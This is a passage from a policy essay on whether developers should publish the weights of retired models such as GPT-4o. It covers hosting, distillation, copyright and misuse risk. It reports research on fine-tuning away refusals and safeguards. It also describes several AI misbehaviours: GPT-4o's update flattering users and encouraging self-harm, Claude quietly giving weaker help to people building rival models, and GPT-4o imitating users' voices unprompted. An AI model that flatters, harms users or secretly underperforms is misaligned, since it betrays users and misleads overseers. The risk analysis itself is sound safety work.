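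Small models can last much longer. Cloudflare had kept Llama 2 for almost three years, and in May it removed only some of the versions. It kept others that work with LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a model to a particular task, to give customers time to train new LoRAs. A host therefore has a reason to keep an old model that its customers have built on, at least if the model is cheap to run.

A model can remain available after one host removes it. Demirer and colleagues noted that fewer models had disappeared from OpenRouter than one might expect. But most open models there depended on very few companies. In late 2025, 137 had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Many others had none. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed only 434 open models in its history, while Hugging Face now holds more than three million models of all kinds. Most of those are variants or experiments that nobody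 would expect a company to host, but they still show that permission to host a model doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### Can buyers trust the hosted copy?

People who pay extra for a particular model need to know that they are getting it. A host can compress the weights, reduce how much text the model can take into account, or change the hidden instructions, and still advertise the model under the same name. Halving the bytes per weight can halve the number of GPUs the host has to rent. The temptation to compress is strongest when a model has few customers, because the host can't fill the server that the full version needs.

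Compression often does little damage, but the buyer can't easily tell whether it has. Demirer and colleagues found that only about 44% of the hosts they compared offered the same context length as the most restrictive host of the same model. Customers who let OpenRouter choose a host may also get different hosts for different requests. Epoch AI's records name the host for some open models, such as Fireworks for Kimi K2.5, so that readers know which copy Epoch tested.

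A casual conversation is a poor test of how much compression has changed a model. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can answer a question well one day and badly the next. Someone who remembers GPT-4o from ChatGPT may also blame compression for a difference caused by the absence of the memories or instructions that ChatGPT supplied.

A better test is to send the same few hundred passages to the host and to an uncompressed reference copy, then measure how much their probabilities for each possible next token differ. Small differences are normal because GPUs round numbers slightly differently, but large ones suggest compression or a different model. If the host doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can compare many sampled answers instead, though smaller changes take more samples to detect.

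If the developer published the weights, anyone could do this check by renting a server for about $31 an hour, running the reference copy and publishing the results. If the developer gave the weights to only one host, customers would have to trust that host or rely on an auditor with access. The developer could make checking easier by publishing a set of passages with the correct probabilities before it shuts the model down. Passing one test would not prove that a host always uses the full model, so testers would have to repeat it without warning.

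### Which models could support a market?

A host would most easily find paying customers for a model that is still competitive when its weights are released. Open models are about four months behind the leading proprietary ones, so a developer would have to release a leading model's weights within roughly four months of launch for it to be the best open-weight model available. Meta came close with Muse Spark 1.2, but companies rarely retire a major model that early. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google is replacing after two months, would be an exception.

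An older model could also earn enough to support a host if it has a distinctive manner and a large following. GPT-4o is the best candidate. A host would have a good chance of covering a year's server rental if the model fits on one server, the licence securely permits sales, the release comes soon and no rival host takes some of the customers. The host would need more subscribers to pay for staff and safeguards, but even several times as many would be a small share of GPT-4o's former users.

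Large hosts could keep offering small models even without much demand, because small models can share GPUs with other models. A retired model would be a reasonable addition if it fits on one GPU and already has businesses built around it. GPT-4o mini might qualify, since its earliest users on OpenRouter were so loyal, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

Large general-purpose models that few people miss have poor prospects, as Grok 2.5 showed. So do models used mainly for programming, including most Claude Sonnets, because programmers switch quickly when something better appears. Such a model may have more users on its last day than GPT-4o has devoted users, and still lose nearly all of them within months.

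## What would the developer give up?

Publishing a retired model's weights can still hurt its developer commercially, even if the model no longer earns money. The files show how the model is built, competitors can train on it without asking, and copyright owners can search it for copies of their work. For GPT-4o, the copyright risk is probably the best commercial reason not to release the weights. The other losses look small by now, although outsiders can't be sure.

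### The dish and the recipe

BlueBeba compares the weights to a cooked dish without the recipe. This is partly right, because nobody could work out OpenAI's training code or most of its training methods from the weights. But a usable release has to include the architecture, which would disclose the model's size and how much of it runs for each token.

Competitors could copy a design choice, such as a way of storing long conversations in less memory. They could also use the model's size to estimate what OpenAI spends on each token, and so how much profit it makes. Both would matter more if OpenAI's current models still share GPT-4o's design.

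The weights also reveal some of what a model was trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how readily models reproduce text from particular books. They concluded that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had very likely been trained on at least parts of books that are also in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The developers had not disclosed whether they used the collection. A competitor could use the same method to learn something about GPT-4o's training data, but not how OpenAI cleaned the data or in what proportions it mixed its sources.

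Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret. OpenAI could sue someone who stole GPT-4o's design, but if it published the weights, it would lose that protection for anything people can learn from the files.

However, good designs are no longer scarce. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI have published the architectures of models that score well above GPT-4o. Some people who know how OpenAI made GPT-4o have also left the company. According to QbitAI, Alexis Conneau, who had the original idea for GPT-4o's conversational voice, left in 2024 and now works at Meta. Joanne Jang, who led the team that shaped how OpenAI's models talk, left in April 2026 and co-founded another AI company. They presumably still have to keep OpenAI's secrets, but they took their general know-how with them.

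Studying an old model closely may also help people attack its successors. Anthropic already treats its older models as a weak point, since it stops them from rereading the reasoning of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

### Would competitors train on it?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A company that wants to distil a private model has to get those outputs from the developer's service, where the developer can look for suspicious patterns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Shivam, in *Open AI models gain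 industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Anthropic in June accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, which Alibaba denied.

A competitor with the weights would not need fraudulent accounts. It could generate as many answers as its GPUs allowed, and it would see the probability of every possible next token, which is more informative than the answer alone. It could also skip distillation and fine-tune the model directly.

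The developer would also lose its means of enforcing limits on how the model is used. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that using Claude to develop competing models breaks its terms of service. The company had also made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping people build frontier language models, at first without telling them when this happened. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after protests and made the restriction visible. A competitor running its own copy of the model could train such a restriction out.

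AI companies disagreed publicly about distillation in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions. Nvidia's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), supported open-weight models and opposed such restrictions. It began with 25 signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's copy. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

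The letter defends distillation as a widely used way of improving and testing models. It acknowledges that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a real concern, but calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them rather than broad restrictions on the technique.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed about targeted measures and rejected a ban on open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which he said could bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. Anthropic also accepts that a company can legitimately distil its own models. The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, and differ mainly over how serious unauthorised copying is and how hard governments should work to stop it.

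In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its new filter wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company turned away significant revenue to do this. The figures cover only Claude, and distillers may have moved to other companies' models. Still, a company that gives up revenue to prevent copying is unlikely to publish weights that anyone could copy.

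Distillers have much less reason to want an old model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says the most valuable material for distillers is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and GPT-4o doesn't write any. A competitor could learn more from gpt-oss, which writes out its reasoning and is already available from OpenAI under a permissive licence. OpenAI would lose more by releasing a retired reasoning model such as GPT-5.

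GPT-4o's manner might still be worth copying. A company that sells AI companions could train a smaller, cheaper model to talk like GPT-4o and offer it to people who miss the original. The release would then have helped a competitor win over some of OpenAI's most devoted former customers.

### Competition with the developer's own products

Axios points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on selling access to closed models. A free model could take customers from their paid services, particularly the cheaper ones. But releasing GPT-4o's weights would hardly affect OpenAI's prices, because better open-weight models are already cheap.

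OpenAI would mainly risk losing subscribers who prefer GPT-4o's manner. If 10,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription to follow the model to another host, OpenAI would lose $2.4 million a year in revenue but save the cost of serving them. QbitAI describes users posting screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions after the January announcement, so some of these customers have already left.

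A promise to publish every retired model would cost the developer more than a single release. A business that expected the model it uses now to become free in 18 months might put off paying for a newer one. But the promise could also persuade cautious businesses to build on the model, because they would know they could keep it. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

### Memorised books and lyrics

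Language models memorize some passages from their training data and can reproduce them. Publishing the weights makes these passages much easier to find and may count as distributing copies of them.

Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. They chose half of the books at random. The rest included well-known books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

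The probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

**p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀**

The probability of generating a whole passage falls quickly with length unless the model is nearly certain of every token. If each token has a 90% probability, a 50-token passage has a probability of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check that models don't reach this level by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

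Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though how much it had memorised varied enormously from book to book. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Share of the book extracted with a probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
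| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it generate the rest of the book. The result was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

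Later work suggests that these tests miss some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted continuations with a few small differences from the original. In one example, the model had no chance of producing a passage exactly but an 86% chance of producing a close match.

Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

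A developer that publishes a model's weights could lose safeguards such as GPT-4.1's refusal, because people with the weights could train it out. Those people could also directly calculate how likely the model is to produce each passage of a book, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had only the models' answers to work from. Authors' lawyers could use those probabilities as evidence. In the two US cases that courts had decided by early 2026, the judges found that training can be fair use (a permitted use of copyrighted work) and noted that the authors had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

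Cooper and colleagues explain why publishing a model could expose its developer to more copyright liability than using it privately. A model that stays on a company's servers resembles an internal working copy, which US courts have often treated leniently. Once the company publishes it, the model is itself the product. If a court decided that the weights contain a copy of a book, it could treat every download as the distribution of another copy. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work, or $75 million for 500 works. A court could also order the copies destroyed, although nobody could find them all. So far, US courts have been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a derivative of the works it was trained on.

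The Regional Court in Munich has been more receptive. In November 2025 it ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that the lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unauthorised copies, even if the models stored them only as probabilities, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that simple requests for the lyrics were enough to produce them.

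OpenAI says the court misunderstood how models work and that models don't hold copies people can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The company has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

In a second GEMA case, against the AI music company Suno, the Munich court held that offering a model to the public was an infringement in its own right. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this court's view of memorisation directly contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The law is unsettled, but OpenAI would take a considerable risk by publishing GPT-4o's weights before its appeal ends. If it lost, it could add filters to its own services but could not recall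 the downloaded copies.

Companies do accept some of this risk. Meta published Llama 3.1 70B and later won the case the authors brought against it. OpenAI published gpt-oss, although it could prepare that model with release in mind. OpenAI could search GPT-4o for memorized works and train it not to recite them before releasing it. But the training might alter the model's behavior, and the later research suggests that a search for exact matches would miss some passages.

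### What the developer might gain

Most of the benefits that the July letter claims for open weights, such as lower costs and more choice, go to customers and the public. The company that publishes a model gets only part of the value and bears the legal risk.

Releasing weights may bring a developer users for its other products, because people who download a model learn the company's tools and may later pay for its services. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited more than 300 million downloads of Google's open Gemma models when he supported the letter. But software developers choose Gemma because Google keeps releasing new versions. Few would start a project with a model from 2024, and OpenAI already offers gpt-oss to those who want open weights.

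Outside research is a more likely gain. Other people could find faults in a retired model, and the developer could use their findings to improve its current models at no cost. Meta can learn from Cooper and colleagues' study, for example, which books Llama memorised in training, though Meta's opponents in court can learn this too.

A release would also win goodwill, especially from the GPT-4o campaigners. But a developer can win some of that goodwill and give up less by promising to preserve the weights without releasing them. QbitAI suggests that OpenAI should make this promise, as Anthropic has.

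Finally, publication could relieve a developer of pressure to keep serving a model. If Anthropic published Claude Opus 3, for example, it could more easily justify no longer serving the model, which would save the cost of servers and upkeep. OpenAI would gain less from publishing GPT-4o, since it has already removed the model from ChatGPT despite protests. A release might also encourage requests for the next retired model. One petition already asks for GPT-5.1 as well.

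### How much can a licence protect?

A developer can use a licence to keep some of these gains while limiting its losses. For example, xAI restricts the use of Grok 2's output for training, and Meta has separate agreements with larger hosts that let it seek a share of their revenue.

Such terms work best against large, lawful companies, which have reputations and money to lose. They could stop Microsoft or Google from selling a competing service based on the model. They would do much less against distillers like those Anthropic describes, who were already breaking its terms of service. Such distillers would also be harder to catch once the weights were public, because the developer would have no record of their requests.

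A licence can't restore the secrecy of a published design or prevent copyright claims by authors and songwriters, who never agreed to it. Restrictive terms also discourage hosts, as the terms for Grok 2 may have done. A licence may do much to limit competition from other hosts, but the developer would still face the copyright risk.

### How fast do the secrets lose value?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a leading model's abilities soon stop being rare. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

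But a competitor can match a model's abilities without discovering how its developer achieved them, for example by using a different design, more computing power or distillation. A method from 2024 could still save money in 2026 if nobody else has found it. And if distillation explains much of the recent catching up, as Amodei suggests, better defences against it could slow competitors and keep old secrets valuable for longer.

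Only OpenAI knows how much of GPT-4o's design remains in its current models, and it has an incentive to overstate it. OpenAI could let an independent expert compare the designs confidentially, or promise to publish GPT-4o once it no longer sells any model built on the same base. Without such evidence, two or three years seems a reasonable guess for how long most design choices stay valuable. GPT-4o is two and a half years old, so commercial secrecy probably justifies little further delay.

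Waiting does less to reduce the copyright risk. The same passages would be in the weights in 2030, and most of the books would still be under copyright. But by then the German courts should have decided whether GPT-4o contains unlawful copies, and OpenAI would have a much better idea of what publication might cost.

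## How much would release add to the danger of misuse?

Publishing GPT-4o's text weights would probably add little to the danger of misuse, because people who mean harm can already download more capable models. Releasing its voice and image abilities would require more caution. So would releasing models that retire about a year after launch, such as Claude Opus 4.1, because developers were worried about some of them when they were new.

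### What the developer can no longer prevent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which fixed the problem for everybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI couldn't withdraw a faulty version of that model in the same way.

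Developers also lose the ability to ban users, because a person running the weights on a rented server has no account to close. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies selling hosted access know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Most people who want GPT-4o back would use such a host, but somebody planning a serious crime would avoid it.

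A model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are released, because people with some skill can train it to stop refusing. In an experiment, OpenAI did this to gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell almost to zero while the model kept its general abilities.

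A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. An attacker can get the model to write the examples. Only one person has to remove the safeguards, since everyone else can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

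Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the training data is harmless. A supporter who trained GPT-4o on old chats to recover a familiar tone might, without noticing, make it more willing to give dangerous advice.

### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model could help somebody do harm, so the possibility of misuse doesn't settle whether to publish one. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, web search and other tools. They divide the analysis into six steps. For fraudulent emails, an analyst would:

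1. describe who would send the emails, how, and with what resources;
2. estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models;
3. list the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws;
4. look for evidence that open models make the problem worse;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. The marginal risk could then be low even if the model writes very convincing emails.

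Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Applying the steps themselves in early 2024, they judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found that open models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, then run it on a laptop, and there was no obvious way to stop them.

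The judgement about software flaws may be out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the same report as saying that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk, but that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

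The added danger depends heavily on what release is compared with. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline. Published GPT-4o weights would clearly be more dangerous than GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, where the company can watch for abuse, but they might add no danger beyond that of the open-weight models anyone can already download. The comparison with open models matters more for the public, because a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can use one of those instead.

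Kapoor and colleagues say that their method isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the danger against the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How OpenAI attacked its own open model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could turn it into. Developers usually test a model only in the form they plan to release, so they learn little about this risk. For OpenAI's test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

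They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make one version for biology and another for hacking. For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to search the web, answer biology questions, and find mistakes planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text.

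In biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's private models. In hacking, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It matched or slightly beat the best of the other open models on three of the tests and was clearly ahead on the fourth. For that test, experts wrote down laboratory protocols they had used and made up errors for the model to diagnose. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It still did worse than human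 experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

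According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published gpt-oss soon afterwards.

The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models to be dangerous too. But it could understate what an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues call their results noisy, though they judge the added risk to be small.

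OpenAI could run the same kind of test on GPT-4o. The release of gpt-oss also changed the baseline for every later release, because anyone looking for a model to misuse has been able to download gpt-oss since August 2025.

### Why filtering comes too late for a finished model

A developer that plans an open release from the start can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which gives an attacker less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The filtering software flagged every document that contained at least two words associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the collection used for most of the training. In the final stage of training, a milder filter used a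 second program to identify and keep the harmless flagged documents.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions related to biological threats and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added to finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps.

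These were small models, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models could also use dangerous information included in a prompt, so an attacker could supply the missing knowledge from a scientific paper. When the researchers combined this with fine-tuning, every defence they tested failed.

The computing for an attack was cheap. A fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost roughly $210 at CoreWeave's rate of about $6.30 per GPU-hour. Good training material could cost an attacker much more. The researchers took theirs from an existing project whose documents and test questions had cost over $200,000 to prepare.

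OpenAI can't apply this method to GPT-4o now. It would have to train a new model on filtered text, and the new model might not talk like the one people miss. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much harder. Casper and colleagues report that even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

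OpenAI used software to filter hazardous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of GPT-4o's training data, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It reused these filters for gpt-oss and also cut several sets of biology text by about half. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained without those cuts. GPT-4o may lack some dangerous details, but OpenAI would have to check how easily an attacker could restore them.

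### Does GPT-4o's 2024 safety rating still hold?

The low ratings that the opensource4o coalition cites as evidence of safety come from the system card of August 2024.

| Risk | Test | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 172 hacking puzzles, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with the internet or GPT-4o; separate questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 69% on the laboratory questions | Low |
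| Persuasion in writing | Political articles and chatbots compared with articles by professional writers | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Borderline medium |
| Persuasion by voice | Over 3,800 people heard recordings or held conversations | 78% of the human effect for recordings, 65% for conversations | Low |
| Acting independently | 100 attempts at tasks such as copying itself and acquiring resources | 0% completed | Low |

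The ratings support the coalition better than one might expect. OpenAI rated the model before taking its safeguards into account, and some participants in the biology test used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The biology rating therefore doesn't depend on refusals that an attacker could remove.

The overall rating was medium because OpenAI used the highest rating in any category. Medium was low enough for OpenAI to offer the model to the public. By August 2025, persuasion was no longer among the three categories of severe risk that the company tracked. If GPT-4o's weights were released, people could use the model to write propaganda cheaply, but they could also do this with many newer open models.

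A bigger problem is that OpenAI tested the mid-2024 model, while the coalition wants the March 2025 version. The faulty update of April 2025 showed how much one version of GPT-4o could differ from the next. OpenAI would need to test the exact weights it planned to publish.

The tests also used old tools. OpenAI gave GPT-4o up to 30 rounds of tool use for each attempt at a hacking puzzle, and the model often failed to change its approach when its first idea didn't work. An attacker could now connect it to better agent software, and a skilled team might also train it to reason step by step before answering. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and more reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised.

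A team with those skills would have little reason to start from GPT-4o, since gpt-oss and many newer open models are already reasoning models and contain more knowledge of dangerous subjects. On OpenAI's 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge, which seems similar to the one used on GPT-4o, the experts' most common answer to each question was right 80% of the time. Zhang reports that the best models, including open ones, scored within five points of the experts.

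#### Voice and images

Voice imitation is harder to dismiss, because one of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the model. GPT-4o can speak in many voices, and in testing it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use a few approved voices and ran a separate program that stopped the output if the voice changed. In OpenAI's tests, the program caught every meaningful change of voice. Somebody with the full weights could run the model without this program and fine-tune it to imitate a particular person, for example to defraud that person's relatives.

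OpenAI called the remaining risk minimal, but it was judging the complete service, including the separate program. The marginal risk may still be modest because other voice-cloning tools already exist, but OpenAI would have to compare GPT-4o with those tools to find out. It would need a similar comparison for images, because sexual pictures of real people were the case in which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

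The #keep4o movement avoided much of this problem in February by asking only for text weights. But OpenAI says a single network handles GPT-4o's text, images and sound. Depending on how OpenAI separated the text version, somebody might be able to restore some of the image and sound abilities, so the company should try to restore them itself before a release. A text-only model would also keep the ability to persuade in writing, the only area in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk above low.

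### Do better open models make an old one harmless?

The existence of better open models is a strong argument that GPT-4o's text abilities would add little to the danger of misuse if its weights were released. By the time GPT-4o's last API versions shut down, people will have had the stronger gpt-oss-120b for 17 months, so a criminal who wants help with malware has no obvious reason to prefer the older model.

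Tessera and Janus similarly argue that withdrawing old models stops very few attackers, because the most dangerous uses require the best abilities available. Their example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. Tessera and Janus argue that older models could not have carried out the attack. They also doubt that losing access to Claude Opus 3 would stop anybody who could still use DeepSeek's models.

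This example becomes less reassuring with time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among Anthropic's newest models in autumn 2025, and the company had retired both by the end of November 2026. Models of the generation that made the attack possible are now old enough that people might ask for their weights. Tessera and Janus were also arguing for continued service, which lets a developer keep monitoring for abuse.

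#### The harder case of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic activated its Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic presumably kept these protections for Opus 4.1, which it launched that August as an update to Opus 4. Publishing the weights would remove any protections that work outside the model.

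Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it. An open-weight model had matched its general test score after about four months. In cybersecurity, open models trail proprietary ones by six to seven months, so they had probably caught up five or six months before Opus 4.1 retired. Publishing its weights might therefore have added little to the danger of misuse, but the margin for error is much smaller than for GPT-4o.

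General scores are also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of pathogens. Casper and colleagues found that the developers of six of the ten most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025 mentioned selecting training data for safety. So an open model could match Opus 4.1's general scores and still have less knowledge of biological weapons. Anthropic would have to compare the models directly on dangerous subjects, after removing the refusals from all of them.

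#### Models that retire sooner

A developer that released every model's weights on the day it retired the model would sometimes be releasing the most capable open-weight model in the world. For example, Google is replacing Gemini 4 Argon after two months, and open models would typically need about two more months to catch up with it.

Newer models also start out more capable. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic retired such a model after a year, its age would not make it safe to publish. A developer should instead wait until open models match the retired model's capabilities in the most dangerous fields.

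Even under this rule, many small steps could eventually give everyone access to very dangerous abilities if every developer can point to an existing model that is nearly as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well as how much it adds. Releasing a model as old as GPT-4o would contribute almost nothing to this gradual spread. Releasing a one-year-old model with serious biological or hacking abilities could contribute more, because it would give attackers another option and make it harder to argue that the next model should stay private.

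### Which tests should a developer run first?

Concordia AI and Z.AI's risk framework, published in November 2026, covers open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to those of the best models. It recommends lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation, for models well below that level. GPT-4o's text abilities would qualify for the lighter measures, but a recently retired model might not. Z.AI publishes its own models, so it has an interest in rules that permit release, but the framework's tests are still demanding.

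A developer should begin by describing the attackers it is worried about. Zhang proposes specifying their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing starts. A lone fraudster with a rented server could misuse GPT-4o's voice, while a biological attack might require a team with a laboratory. The tests should cover a well-funded team even if such teams are rare, because a single one could remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

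The developer should then attack the exact version it plans to publish by training out the refusals, fine-tuning the model on dangerous subjects and connecting it to current tools. Concordia AI and Z.AI also want tests of other changes, such as editing the weights directly, compressing the model or merging it with another. If OpenAI releases a text-only version of GPT-4o, it should also test whether voice or image generation can be restored.

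The developer should then compare the retired model with the best open models available at the time. It should alter those models in the same way, which OpenAI didn't do in its gpt-oss study. If the retired model is no more useful to an attacker than the open models, the marginal risk is low. The developer should repeat the comparison if the release is delayed by several months or if the model gets extra safety training, as Meta's Muse Spark Open did.

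Outside auditors need full access to the weights, because they can't test most forms of tampering through an API. Such audits would improve considerably on common practice. Of the ten most downloaded open-weight model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss had a developer that reported testing what attackers could do by altering the model.

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort the results into three zones:

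- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered copies, so the developer can publish the weights.
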